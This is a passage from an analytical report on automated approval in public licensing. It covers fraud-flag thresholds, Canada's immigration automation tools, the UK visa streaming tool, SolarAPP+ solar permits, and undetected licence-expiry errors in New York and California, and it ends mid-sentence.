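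In practice, the number of staff may determine the threshold. If an authority has enough people to review 600 files, someone will set the threshold to produce about 600 flags. The authority has then accepted 94 improper approvals, perhaps without anyone having seen that number. Although the threshold looks like a technical setting, the people who answer for the licensing scheme should decide it, because it determines how much risk the public bears to save on staff.

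An authority that flags applications can run out of investigators, as Canada did when following up reports about students who already had permits. In 2023 and 2024, schools reported 153,324 students who might be breaking their permit conditions, according to CP24's *Auditor general report finds reforms to international student program fell short* (2026). IRCC could afford about 2,000 investigations a year and completed 4,057, fewer than 3% of the cases reported. In 1,654 of those investigations, the student never replied.

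The department's deputy minister, Ted Gallivan, told a parliamentary committee that many of the reports were probably discrepancies, not fraud, and that the department should have had the evidence to show it. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration's *Evidence* (2026), he also argues that the number of high-risk cases "ought to drive the budget, rather than the other way around". But an authority can generate as many high-risk cases as it likes by lowering the threshold, so it has to know how many of the extra flags would be right before it can argue for a bigger budget.

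### Harmless oddities and ordinary-looking fraud

The railway café and the wedding café show the basic weakness of looking for unusual applications. Many unusual applicants have done nothing wrong. Someone who has fled a war, for example, may have five addresses in three years and no bank statements. People who commit fraud also have good reason to make their applications look ordinary.

A dishonest consultant who files hundreds of applications is well placed to learn what an ordinary one looks like. This is why Canada's forged acceptance letters were dangerous. Many of the students apparently believed their letters were real, so even an interview might not have exposed the fraud.

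Fast-track routes can make forgery easier. Canada's Student Direct Stream, now closed, offered faster processing of study permits to applicants from certain countries who could show a standard set of documents. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA, 2026) reports that the stream "had a high rate of fraudulent activity". CBSA doesn't explain why, but forgers may have learned which documents to produce from the published conditions, as they could from a pre-check's list.

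An outlier score can become less effective at detecting a fraud as the fraud spreads. If 500 cafés submit the same false figure, they pull the average towards it, so the figure looks more normal. Software that links applications may still find the group if they share something that honest applicants don't.

### Learning past officers' habits

Another problem with a trained model is that its examples come from the places officials chose to inspect. Suppose 5% of food trucks and 5% of cafés break the rules, but inspectors examine 40% of the trucks and only 10% of the cafés. Out of 1,000 of each, they will find 20 trucks and 5 cafés breaking the rules. A model trained on violations per licence would rate trucks as four times as risky. If the council then sends even more inspectors to the trucks, next year's records will seem to confirm that rating.

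Complaint data can be biased in a similar way. Jurkevicius and Hsu cite a simulation of predictive policing in which the predicted hotspots shifted towards some areas because residents there reported crime more often. They also cite Chinese data in which the number of environmental complaints varied with income and internet access. Inspectors could not verify about a quarter of those complaints. Jurkevicius and Hsu therefore treat complaints as background information, not as proof of a violation.

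Training on confirmed fraud, as Canada does, avoids treating an officer's hunch as a fact. But officers can confirm fraud only in the files they investigate, so the training data still leave out any fraud in the other files.

### What the system never learns

At the end of the year, the authority with 50,000 renewals knows that 140 flags were right and 1,494 were wrong. It records the other 48,366 renewals as proper, including the 60 improper ones the detector missed. If most of those 60 came from cafés with undeclared catering, a detector retrained on these records may give such cafés lower scores.

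The authority also can't tell that the detector missed anything. It can calculate that 8.6% of the flags were right, but not that the detector caught only 70% of the improper renewals, because it doesn't know about the other 60. To find out, staff would also have to examine some cleared renewals, preferably chosen at random.

IRCC's staff used to choose some files for verification at random and others based on their impressions of where fraud was common. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool gives them better evidence for choosing, so they will presumably find more fraud per check. But random checks could reveal kinds of fraud that nobody had seen before. If the tool's suggestions replaced random checks entirely, the department would mostly find kinds of fraud it already knew about.

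Authorities can also fail to act on fraud they find. IRCC investigations identified 800 people who had obtained study permits with false documents or information, but the department followed up on none of them. Most later applied for other permits, and the department approved more than half of those applications, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *International Student Program reforms controlled growth, fell short on improving integrity* (2026). Auditor General Karen Hogan told the committee that officers check many later applications only lightly because they assume the first check was rigorous.

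According to University Affairs' *No more ‘soft touch’ on student visa fraud, IRCC vows*, Gallivan acknowledged that the suspected frauds nobody followed up were intelligence the department "couldn't put into the analytics system". The department now analyses each fraud it finds and screens new visa applications for the same pattern. This should stop repeats, but only after someone finds the first case.

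### The UK's visa streaming tool

Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk. An officer who could see the rating then decided each application. In 2017 the tool used a series of yes/no questions. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, describes a later version, an Access database that added up scores for factors such as nationality, age, occupation and travel history. It also scored breaches of immigration rules by similar applicants, using data the Home Office updated quarterly.

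The press called the tool AI, as in ITPro's *Home Office to scrap 'racist' AI tool for visa applications*. In *Visas*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Malhotra (2024) gives the government's position that it "did not use Artificial Intelligence". Bolt's descriptions support the minister, since people chose the factors and updated the scores.

The colour affected how much attention an application got. At one visa office, in Croydon, managers expected an officer to decide 75 green visitor applications a day, or 25 red ones, which is about 6 minutes for each green and 17 for each red. Managers also reviewed decisions to approve a red or refuse a green, but mostly didn't review decisions that matched the colour.

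In January and February 2017, Croydon's officers refused 51% of the red visitor applications and under 4% of the green ones. These figures can't show whether the tool worked, because red applicants may have been less likely to qualify, or the colour may have influenced the officers. The Home Office could have tested for this by having some officers decide applications without seeing the colour.

Bolt warned in 2017 that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool", which the Home Office strongly disputed. On the next inspection, his team was confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications, and Bolt watched one officer approve two linked red applications after examining the evidence. The inspectors were less sure that every green application was assessed individually. Croydon was approving 99.5% of green visitor applications from Africa.

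The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, took the Home Office to court with the support of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology. They were concerned about the red ratings, and argued that the tool discriminated by race and trapped some nationalities in a feedback loop. Kelly reported in *Home Office Scraps ‘Racist’ Visa Application Algorithm* that Foxglove's director called the result "speedy boarding" for white people.

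UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that the Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities and automatically gave applicants with those nationalities a red rating, which made refusal more likely. A nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as visa overstays. Refusals that followed a red rating therefore helped to keep the nationality on the list.

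An extreme example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 equally honest applicants, only one country is on the list, and the colour alone determines the outcome. Croydon's rates would then imply 514 refusals for the listed country and 36 for the other. The listed country would have 14 times as many adverse events, although its applicants were no worse.

The real effect must have been weaker, because officers did consider the evidence and the tool also used data on what visa holders did after they arrived. The campaigners argued that these data were biased too, since immigration raids had targeted particular nationalities. The loop could occur without machine learning, as long as officials counted their own refusals as evidence of risk.

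The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory. It withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court heard the case, so no judge ruled on the feedback loop. It said the withdrawal did not mean it accepted the allegations. The system that now routes visitor applications, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, does not use AI either, according to Malhotra.

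## Approving routine cases automatically

Croydon's officers approved nearly all green visitor applications, spending about six minutes on each. An authority with similar applications may ask whether an officer needs to review them at all. If not, it has to choose which licences software may approve and which parts of each decision to automate.

A council can automate part of a decision. When a café renews its licence, software can check whether the owner has paid the fee and whether the council has suspended the licence, but not whether the kitchen is still suitable. The council could have an officer assess the kitchen before renewal, or it could let the software issue the licence and rely on the next inspection to check the kitchen.

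### What software can approve safely

A rule suits automation if applying it takes no judgement. A program can check whether a licence is suspended, but deciding whether an applicant is "a suitable person" takes judgement, and a program would probably use a count of something instead, such as convictions. Staff can also use judgement in the applicant's favour, as when Seattle's staff waived a survey for the basement, so a program should pass such cases to someone with the discretion to decide them.

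The facts should also come from the institution that created them. A school can confirm whether it admitted a student, and a court can confirm whether it convicted someone, so an applicant can't change either answer by editing a PDF. India's instant food renewals relied on a ticked box, which the owner of the wedding café would have ticked in good faith. Last year's file can't replace the source, because a match with it shows only that the applicant gave the same answer twice.

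The authority should be able to reverse an automatic approval. It can cancel a food licence, but cancelling a tree removal permit is no use once the tree has been cut down. Even when the law allows cancellation, a wrong approval can hurt the person who received it, because they may have already acted on it. For example, a student whose permit extension was a mistake may already have paid a year's tuition.

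Finally, a later check should catch wrong approvals, preferably before they do harm. For example, an inspector can visit a new solar installation before the owner switches it on. If a food inspector first visits a caterer eight months after its first event, that is too late to prevent harm from the meals already served. The check must also be able to detect the fault that the approval missed. An eye test, for instance, won't reveal a bus driver's heart condition.

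Few licences do well on all four tests, and a strong later check can make up for facts that nobody verified. But the tests matter more for software than for staff, because a program with a wrong rule repeats the same mistake on every application the rule covers, while a clerk's misreading of a form affects only that application.

### Canada's range of tools

Canada uses the most automation for its electronic travel authorisation. An automated system can apply fixed rules written by officers to approve an applicant's eligibility (whether they meet the programme's requirements) and admissibility (whether crime, security or health is a reason to keep them out). According to the Government of Canada, the final decision is also automated for some applicants. Travellers still meet a border officer on arrival, which reduces the risk of automating these decisions. Canada uses the same approach for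 some applications to its emergency travel programme for Ukrainians.

IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* (2023) describes a tool that uses officers' rules to identify routine work permit extension applications and approve their eligibility. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) calls this finding a "positive eligibility determination", and the tool makes no negative ones.

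The officer makes the final decision but has been asked to assess only admissibility. If the tool wrongly finds that a graduate qualifies for a work permit, a search for criminal convictions won't expose the mistake. The officer's review is a good check on the tool only if it also covers eligibility.

The tools for visitor records, overseas visitor visas and spouse or partner sponsorship all combine officers' rules with machine-learned ones. The sponsorship tool approves both partners' eligibility in routine cases, which is surprising because officers handling these applications have to judge whether a relationship is genuine. If the learned rules reflect past approvals, a case counts as routine partly because the couple resembles couples that officers approved before, and a sham couple can try to look like them.

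Canada can also automate only part of an application. When a private group sponsors a refugee, a system may automatically approve the sponsor using officers' rules, but an officer reviews the refugee's eligibility and admissibility.

The newest of these tools approves the eligibility of students who want to extend a study permit from inside Canada. IRCC released the tool's impact assessment on 12 November 2025 and modified the record in March 2026, according to the Open Government Portal. The tool is a decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions such as whether the applicant's passport is valid and whether the acceptance letter comes from an approved school (Immigration News Canada, *Canada’s New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions*, 2025). IRCC trained the model only on data from 2024 onwards, because Canada changed its student programme around the start of that year and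 older decisions followed outdated rules. Students were waiting 162 days on average for an extension.

It is not clear that this tool avoids decisions that require judgement. According to Immigration News Canada, the assessment describes routine applications as those that meet all the non-discretionary requirements, but also lists among the risks that the system makes findings requiring "judgment or discretion".

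The training data may also be flawed, because many of the extensions approved since 2024 may have received only the light checks that Canada's auditor general described.

IRCC withholds the tool's rules and analysis from the officers who handle these extensions to prevent automation bias. This should stop officers from drawing conclusions about an applicant when the tool makes no finding. But when the tool has approved eligibility, the officer has no analysis to review and may reconsider eligibility only if something in the admissibility check contradicts the approval.

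The passport tool checks that an adult's renewal application matches the file from their last passport and that there is no restriction or other reason to deny a new passport. If any check fails, an officer takes over. A separate facial recognition system compares the new photograph with earlier ones and sends mismatches to an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports*.

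Someone who got their first passport under a false name will match the old file at renewal, including their face. The design is still reasonable because officers examine every first application, but each automated renewal is only as reliable as that examination.

IRCC introduced online renewals slowly. In a briefing for its incoming minister, IRCC (2025) reported opening them to a limited number of people in December 2024 and planning to raise the volume to 500 a day. According to the same briefing, automated decisions on adult renewals reduced "processing requirements for approximately 35% across all application types". The 35% could mean either the share of applications affected or the amount of work saved.

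### Tools that can only approve

None of these tools can refuse an application. A refusal can mean losing a job or a year of study, so the applicant deserves reasons from a person who has read the file. The rule also adds little work if most applications succeed, since officers then handle only a small share of them.

The table shows what can happen to an application.

| | Tool approves | Tool passes the case on |
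|---|---|---|
| Applicant qualifies | Correct and quick | Officer decides later |
| Applicant does not qualify | Wrong approval | Officer decides |

As with Iowa's renewals, the approve-only rule prevents wrong refusals by machine but not silent errors.

Discussions of these tools often overlook wrong approvals. Immigration News Canada says that if the study permit tool makes a mistake, a routine application would probably go to a human. This covers only the error in the top right corner of the table and leaves out applications the tool wrongly approves. The impact assessment has a similar gap. It treats the effects of a decision as reversible because a refused student can reapply within 90 days or go to court, but the tool can't refuse students, and those it wrongly approves have no reason to do either.

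The imbalance can also affect how an authority adjusts its rules. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications and should refuse 300 of them. Under narrow rules, it automatically approves 5,000, including 10 it should have refused. It then widens the rules and automatically approves 8,000, including 80 it should have refused.

Everyone in the office can see the benefit, because officers have 2,000 files to read instead of 5,000. The 70 additional wrong approvals don't appear in any statistic. The residual error rate has risen from 0.2% to 1% overall, but it is 2.3% among the 3,000 newly cleared applications. The narrow rules had left these applications out because they were harder.

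Officers also approve some of the wrong people, so it is useful to compare the tool's errors with theirs. IRCC reviews its tools to make sure their results are consistent with a full human review. This can reveal that a tool is laxer than the officers, but not a mistake they both make. Another department sometimes examines a tool too, as Global Affairs Canada did in its *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*.

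### Instant permits for rooftop solar

No published results for any Canadian tool show what happens after approval. The best figures come from SolarAPP+, a website that issues permits for rooftop solar panels in the United States. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a federal laboratory, developed the website, launched it in July 2021 and handed it over to a nonprofit, the SolarAPP Foundation, in December 2024.

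Suppose a contractor in Tucson, Arizona, wants to put 15 solar panels on a bungalow. The contractor enters the make of the panels, the inverter that converts their output for household use, the size of the wires and the rating of the breakers. The software compares these with the electrical and building codes. If everything complies, the contractor pays and gets the permit at once. The software also produces a checklist and wiring diagrams for the city's inspector, who visits after the installation to check that it matches the approved design. The software checks the codes using fixed rules and calculations, and doesn't use a model to predict what a reviewer would do.

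Harder projects go to the city's ordinary review. SolarAPP+ does not cover ground-mounted panels, apartment buildings, commercial systems or panels held down by weights, according to the SolarAPP Foundation's *What types of systems are eligible for SolarAPP+ review?*. The City of La Quinta's *SolarAPP+ Eligibility Criteria* also rule out carports and any change to the building's structure, and require a contractor with all the necessary licences.

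Much depends on the inspector because the software doesn't require a site plan, so it can't check whether the panels leave the clear paths that firefighters need on a roof. The SolarAPP Foundation's *How is the location of the solar system identified* explains that the contractor promises to follow the rules and the inspector checks. On the four tests, the software uses mostly numerical rules and there is an inspection before the system goes live, but approval of the roof layout relies on the contractor's promise.

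California was the first state to require instant solar permits, according to Canary Media, and more than 70 local authorities adopted SolarAPP+ in the last months of 2023, largely because of that law. Most of the country has not followed, and in March 2026 an assessment of state solar permitting gave 24 states a D and 22 an F, according to pv magazine USA's *New report finds adoption of solar permitting best practices eludes even the best states* (2026). Maryland's law requires instant-permitting software but has loopholes.

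### Time saved

The laboratory has reviewed SolarAPP+ every year, comparing its permits with permits that staff in the same places reviewed the usual way. *SolarAPP+ Performance Review* (Cook, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2022) is the first full-year review. *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2022 Data)* (Cook, Yu and colleagues, 2023) and *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) cover the next two years. The newest is *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (NLR, 2026), published under the laboratory's new name.

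| Year of data | Instant permits | Business days saved, application to passed inspection | Staff hours saved | Instant projects that failed an inspection | Ordinary projects that failed an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,291 | 13 | 3,300 | 17% | 27% |
| 2022 | 11,092 | 13 | 9,900 | 17% | 24% |
| 2023 | 18,906 | 14.5 | 15,400 | 35% | 29% |
| 2024 | 37,393 | 12 | 18,400 | – | – |

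The staff hours are estimates, as nobody timed the staff. Local authorities told the laboratory that reviewing a permit by hand takes 25 to 60 minutes. The 2023 figure is the midpoint of that range, 42.5 minutes, multiplied by 18,906 permits and 2,879 revisions.

SolarAPP+ may not have caused all of the measured 14.5-day difference in project time. In 2023, the median ordinary permit for a system without a battery spent seven business days in review, so removing that wait doesn't by itself explain the difference. Some of it may be time that ordinary applicants spent on corrections, which the seven days exclude. Some may also come from contractors who use SolarAPP+ and finish their work sooner anyway.

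### Inspection failures

In the first review, 17% of SolarAPP+ projects in seven jurisdictions failed at least one inspection, compared with 27% of ordinary projects. The gap was statistically significant in three of the seven, including Tucson, where it was about 10 percentage points, plus or minus two. In Menifee, California, SolarAPP+ projects failed significantly more often. The following year, the figures were 17% and 24% across 12 jurisdictions.

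The 2023 data reversed the result. Across 11 jurisdictions, 35% of instant projects without batteries failed, compared with 29% of ordinary ones. Cook and colleagues attribute the reversal largely to Phoenix, which issued more SolarAPP+ permits than any other city. Without Phoenix, 23% of instant projects and 26% of ordinary ones failed.

Many of Phoenix's projects must have failed. If it had issued half of the instant permits in the comparison, 47% of its instant projects would have failed. Its ordinary projects also failed more often than average, since leaving them out lowers the failure rate for ordinary projects from 29% to 26%.

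This matters because a combined figure can mislead when cities have different failure rates. For example, one city's inspectors might fail 50% of projects and another's 20%, regardless of how the permit was issued. If the stricter city had 80% of the instant permits and 20% of the ordinary ones, the combined failure rates would be 44% for instant permits and 26% for ordinary ones, even though the type of permit made no difference in either city. Within Phoenix, instant projects did have a higher failure rate than ordinary ones, so differences between cities can't be the whole explanation for the combined gap, but they may have widened it.

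The same effect could have made SolarAPP+ look better in 2021, when Tucson issued 51% of the instant permits in the review but only 17% of the ordinary ones. Comparisons within each city are therefore more informative than the totals. In 2023, instant projects did as well as or better than ordinary ones in seven of the 11 places.

The abstract of the 2024 review reports the time saved but no inspection failure rate. A newer rate would be useful because the share of SolarAPP+ permits that included a battery rose from about a quarter in 2023 to nearly three quarters in 2024. The 2023 comparison of battery projects found no worse results for instant permits in any of six jurisdictions, but it included only 156 inspections of instant projects.

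### Simpler projects or better installers

SolarAPP+ may have had good early results partly because it gets the easy projects. Its eligibility rules send the difficult ones to ordinary review, where they may raise the failure rate. Cook and colleagues compared the equipment in SolarAPP+ projects with the wider US market and found fairly small differences. The median system without a battery had a capacity of 6 kilowatts, against 7 in the market as a whole, and the popular inverter brands were similar. But this comparison is with the national market rather than with ordinary permits in the same cities, and inverter brand is little help in judging the condition of a roof.

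Comparing projects with and without batteries is a slightly better test, because batteries make a project more complicated. In 2022, 17% of instant projects failed, whether or not they had a battery. Among ordinary projects, 25% failed without a battery and 22% with one. A difference in the share of projects with batteries therefore can't explain that year's gap in failure rates, though other kinds of complexity might.

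The other possibility is that better installers chose SolarAPP+. The contractors in the pilot had to be trained to use the software efficiently, according to NREL's *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis*. About half of Tucson's installers were using it in 2021, and they could easily have differed from the rest. As the number of installers grew from 102 in 2021 to 668 in 2023, the advantage of instant projects shrank from 10 points to 3, even with Phoenix excluded. That would fit with the most careful installers joining first, but the cities in the comparison also changed.

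Comparing the same installer's instant and ordinary projects in the same city would do much to settle the question, but the reviews don't do this. Cook and colleagues call the idea that SolarAPP+ reduces failures a "working hypothesis", which seems right. Another reason for caution is that the laboratory was evaluating its own software.

The inspection results may soon be out of date for another reason. In January 2025 SolarAPP+ stopped requiring new installers to take a training course, according to the SolarAPP Foundation's *Software Releases* (2026). All the inspection figures above predate that change.

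### What an inspection can miss

A failed inspection is also a poor measure of a wrong approval. In 2023, 78% of the SolarAPP+ failures with a known cause involved the quality of the work, and 13% involved inspections that had to be rescheduled, usually because nobody was there. A plan reviewer can't prevent either problem. The figures give some reassurance that dropping the plan review did not leave inspectors with a large number of bad installations, at least outside Phoenix, but they don't show how many of the approved designs broke the code.

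The inspector may not find those designs, because the checklist comes from the same software that approved them. The checklist is meant to confirm that the installation matches the design, and it will match even a wrong design if the contractor follows it exactly.

In release notes on 20 October 2026, the SolarAPP Foundation announced that it had fixed a check on rapid shutdown devices, which cut the voltage on a roof in an emergency. Solar panels produce a higher voltage in the cold, so the software was supposed to check that the device could handle the voltage at the site's coldest temperature, but the check "wasn't running correctly". For example, a panel that gives 50 volts at 25°C might give 56 at −15°C, and the software could have approved it with a device built for at most 55.

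In August the foundation repaired another faulty check, on certain aluminium wiring. In September it added a correction for air temperature to some wire-size calculations, to match the electrical code. Wires can safely carry less current in hot places, so without the correction the software can approve a wire that is too thin. The notes don't include the number of permits issued while these checks were faulty, or any record of someone reviewing those permits. At the 2024 rate SolarAPP+ issues about 100 permits a day, though probably only a few involve equipment close enough to a limit for the faults to matter.

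The software also wrongly rejected some panels with built-in inverters and flagged circuits that were exactly at the permitted limit. A contractor who can't get a permit for a lawful design will soon call customer support, but one whose undersized wire was approved has no reason to.

Only a relative handful of the more than 40,000 US permitting authorities let inspectors check solar installations remotely, and many of those that do are in California, according to Canary Media. A California bill, AB 1738, would make remote inspections available to households across the state, according to PV Tech's *California advances bill enabling remote inspections of residential solar and storage systems*. Remote inspections may work well for most roofs, but SolarAPP+ leaves the firefighters' paths and the workmanship for the inspector to check. A city that uses SolarAPP+ with remote inspections should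 find out whether its inspectors can still see both.

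## How wrong approvals go unnoticed

Tens of thousands of foreign nationals hold New York commercial driving licences, the kind needed for trucks and buses. Many are allowed to stay in the United States only until a certain date. The state's records system, COMPASS, issued some of them licences that expired years after that date.

In 2025, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which oversees the states' commercial licensing, sampled 200 of these drivers' records. At the time, 32,606 such licences and learner's permits were in force. FMCSA (2025) judged 107 of the 200 non-compliant. In 101 cases the licence expired later than the driver's immigration papers, and in the other six the state had not shown that it had seen valid papers. A court has since rejected the legal basis for the main finding, but New York does not dispute the dates.

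### One driver's licence

One of the 101 is JM, a driver who got a commercial licence on 7 February 2025. JM's federal work card then had 104 days left before it expired on 22 May 2025, so it was valid proof that JM was lawfully in the country.

New York made sure that licences meeting the federal REAL ID standard, which people can use as identification for boarding planes, expired no later than the holder's lawful stay. For all other licences, COMPASS applied a default expiry of eight years without using the date on the work card.

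JM's licence runs for seven years and three months, until 7 May 2032. When someone with an ordinary licence gets a commercial one, COMPASS keeps the old expiry date, so JM probably held an ordinary licence that ran until May 2032.

When the work card expired in May 2025, the licence stayed valid. New York checks a driver's papers again at renewal, which for JM was almost seven years away. JM had no reason to complain about a long licence, and an employer or police officer who looked at it would have seen nothing wrong.

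JM may also have renewed the work card on time and been entitled to drive throughout. FMCSA compared dates, so its finding can't show how many of the 101 drivers later lost their right to stay. It also counted a licence that ran ten days too long the same as one that ran more than eleven years too long.

### New York's answer

New York replied that no federal rule required the two dates to match. It pointed out that FMCSA had reviewed its licensing several times without objecting, and had added an explicit requirement only in September 2025. FMCSA answered in its *Notice of Final Determination of Substantial Noncompliance* (2026) that the requirement was implied, because states could accept only unexpired papers. It said its earlier reviews had focused on other matters.

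The state also sent more documents for the six drivers whose papers it had apparently not checked. FMCSA accepted that the documents seemed to settle five of the cases, which left one unexplained record out of 200.

On 13 November 2026 a federal appeals court sided with New York. The court held that the old rules required valid papers at the time of application but did not require the licence to expire when those papers did (Rahman, 2026, *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers*). The Transportation Department still maintains that such long licences make no sense (Neumeister and Funk, 2026, *Appeals court says US wrongly withheld highway funds to NY over immigrant licenses*).

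On the court's reading, the 101 long licences were not wrong approvals when New York issued them. The state may have chosen the eight-year term deliberately, since it did match the dates for REAL ID licences. But the case still shows how long such a practice can go unexamined. Federal officials reviewed New York's programme repeatedly but examined these dates only after the president ordered FMCSA in April 2025 to look for irregularities in this type of licence.

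### California's REAL IDs

California's error is a clearer example because the state admits it. On 31 December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2025) announced that some immigrants' REAL IDs had the wrong expiry date. Each card should have expired when its holder's authorised stay ended, but in some cases a software setting from 2006 applied the standard renewal period instead.

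The department is notifying about 325,000 people, or 1.5% of the state's REAL ID holders. It says it correctly verified with the federal government that all of them were lawfully in the country when it issued the cards. The approvals were therefore correct when they were made, but the cards were valid for too long.

The department found the error while reviewing its old computer systems. The setting was by then 19 years old.

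### What carries over to AI

Both systems followed fixed rules, and neither used AI. Some features of these errors would be the same with AI. For example, a bus driver whom a learned model wrongly approves has no more reason to complain than JM had.

AI can also give the right answer to too narrow a question. California's system correctly established that people were lawfully present but didn't use the date their stay would end. A language model used to check whether JM's work card was valid in February 2025 should confirm that it was, but that wouldn't prevent the licence from being given an expiry date in 2032.

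Third, both kinds of software produce an ordinary-looking result for an unusual case. COMPASS could assign eight years to anyone. A statistical model can score an applicant unlike any in its training data, and that score looks like any other unless someone has built in a warning.

Errors are harder to trace with AI. California could estimate how many people were affected because the fault followed a rule, so staff could search the records for cards that outlasted the holder's authorised stay. If a learned model wrongly approves someone, there may be no single rule to search for, and staff would have to examine other approvals to find those with the same fault.

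AI errors can also be less consistent than those of a fixed rule, which treats identical cases the same way. A language model may read the date correctly on one scan and misread it on a slightly blurrier one. California's setting stayed the same for 19 years, but a supplier can replace a language model overnight, which may remove some errors and introduce others.

A model trained on New York's past decisions could also learn to issue the same long licences.

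A language model asked to look for anything odd in JM's file might flag the seven-year gap without being told to compare the two dates, whereas COMPASS could compare them only if a programmer had thought to add that check. The model would presumably raise some needless flags too.

No official audit appears to have traced wrongly approved licences to a machine-learning model, including a language model. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because authorities seldom check whether their automated approvals were correct.

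The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) surveyed 13 agencies that made 148 million decisions in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automated and none used AI. The auditors examined three schemes closely, including learner's permits for drivers. The agencies running them worked systematically to make sure their IT systems functioned correctly, but did little to check whether the fully automated decisions were right.

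COMPASS applied its default exactly as programmed, so testing whether the software worked as designed would not have caught New York's long licences.

### Causes of silent errors

California's default setting covered a case nobody had thought of. The standard renewal period was right for citizens, but it could run past a noncitizen's authorised stay. A programmer who tested the software on typical applicants would have found nothing wrong.

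Another cause is stale data. By September 2025, Canada's immigration department had checked 841,403 acceptance letters with the schools named on them. Schools had cancelled 8,666, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, which counts these separately from the 12,131 letters flagged for possible fraud. A cancelled letter can be genuine, so an officer who examined only the document would have had no reason to doubt it.

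Data can also be wrong from the start. In 2013 the US immigration service sent 2,466 people green cards, which prove permanent residence, that were valid for ten years instead of two. The source database contained incorrect data, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit *Better Safeguards Are Needed in USCIS Green Card Issuance* (2016). The error could hurt the recipients, because holders of two-year cards must apply to have the conditions on their residence removed, and someone whose card is valid for ten years may not realise that they need to.

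Software sometimes keeps applying old rules after the law changes. According to the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, the old rules for commercial licences let a foreign driver qualify with any unexpired work card or an approved I-94, a form that documents lawful entry. On 29 September 2025 FMCSA restricted the licences to people with certain visas. The court suspended that change on 10 November, and a final version took effect on 16 March 2026. The final version generally limits a licence to one year or the end of the driver's authorised stay, whichever comes first.

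The correct decision on the same application could therefore change three times in under six months. An eight-year default that was lawful on 15 March would have produced unlawful licences the next day unless someone had changed it. Even FMCSA had trouble keeping track, writing that all the New York transactions it listed came before the September rule, although two are dated 20 October and 4 November 2025.

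A document with false contents may also pass because it is present. This happened with the forged papers behind some of the 800 Canadian study permits mentioned earlier. Of those permit holders, 124 later applied for permanent residence, and 105 got it.

A correct document can also be misread. For example, a model might read the expiry date on a smudged work card as 2028 instead of 2026. A clerk or a model could also mistake one category for another, because the work card gives the reason for a person's lawful presence only as a code, while the I-94 gives it in plain English.

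The green card audit describes a related failure in moving data between systems. A faulty date pattern gave about 170 people cards that wrongly showed a January birth date, an error they could at least see for themselves.

The café's renewal, with its undeclared weddings, is an example of a declaration repeated after circumstances changed.

Finally, a required check may not happen, as with the faulty SolarAPP+ check on rapid shutdown devices. DHS OIG (2017) found that more than 200 people had become US citizens without proper background checks, amid problems with the immigration service's new case system. If a system records a missing result the same way as a clean one, staff can't tell which checks were missed.

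The causes differ in whether a careful person could find the error by reading the file again.

| Cause | Can a reviewer find it in the file? |
|---|---|
| Default that covers an unforeseen case | Yes, by comparing the dates |
| Stale or wrong data | Often not, because the correct fact is held elsewhere |
| Changed law, unchanged rule | Yes, if the reviewer knows which law applied that day |
| False document accepted because it is present | Rarely, unless the issuer is asked |
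| Misread document | Yes, by reading the original |
| Declaration repeated after a change | No, someone has to ask or visit |
| Check that did not take place | Yes, if the system keeps a record of its checks |

An authority that reviews old approvals using only the documents on file will therefore undercount the wrong ones. It may find the misread dates, but it will miss the wedding catering because the documents don't mention it.

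Old records can also make a correct approval look wrong. For the five drivers whose cases New York later settled, the state first gave FMCSA work cards that had expired before it issued the licences. It provided the papers that supported the approvals only with its formal response.

### Repeated and scattered errors

Suppose an authority receives 10,000 licence renewals, 100 of them from people with a temporary right to stay, and its clerks make mistakes on 1% of files of every kind. They would get about 100 renewals wrong, including perhaps one from a person with a temporary right to stay.

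The authority then switches to a program that handles every renewal correctly except those 100, which it always gets wrong. The error rate is still 1%, so an average over all renewals would not show that the program is wrong for everyone in one group.

Software repeats its errors because it applies the same rule to every similar case. Clerks' errors tend to be less consistent because they have different causes, such as tiredness, interruptions or pages stuck together. A clerk who gets one temporary stay wrong may get the next one right, or ask a colleague about it.

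If a clerk wrongly approves 100 applications and a second clerk independently catches nine in ten of those mistakes, about 10 remain. If a program makes the 100 mistakes, running it again catches none of them. A program from another supplier would help only if it didn't share the fault that caused them. Both programs might have that fault if their suppliers worked from the same incomplete instructions.

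When one rule causes repeated errors, they are easier to trace once someone finds the first. Staff who notice a wrong date for a person with a temporary stay can find the rule that produced it, and then the other 99 cases it affected. Finding one clerk's slip may not help them find any others.

The green card audit shows that errors can be rare overall but occur in large batches. In the 2015 financial year, errors affected 0.48% of roughly 2 million cards, or about one in 200. The audit's list suggests that about 10,100 faulty cards came from five incidents rather than from occasional slips on single cards. In one incident, a software update counted the two-year term of 772 conditional residents' cards from the wrong starting date.

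Staff can repeat errors too. In another of the five incidents, immigration officers entered the approval date in the wrong field, and about 3,700 cards showed the wrong start date for the holder's residence. A confusing screen or a bad instruction can lead many clerks to make the same mistake, much as a faulty rule does.

Errors by language models are probably partly systematic and partly random. For example, a model may misread dates mainly on one country's certificates, but still read some of them correctly. This could badly affect applicants with those certificates, while staff who see a few correct examples could conclude that there is no problem.

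### How wrong licences accumulate

An authority renews 40,000 licences a year, each for five years, and 0.5% of the renewals are wrong. That makes 200 wrong licences in the first year. If nobody finds them, there will be 400 after two years and 1,000 after five. From then on, 200 expire each year and 200 new ones replace them, so the total stays at

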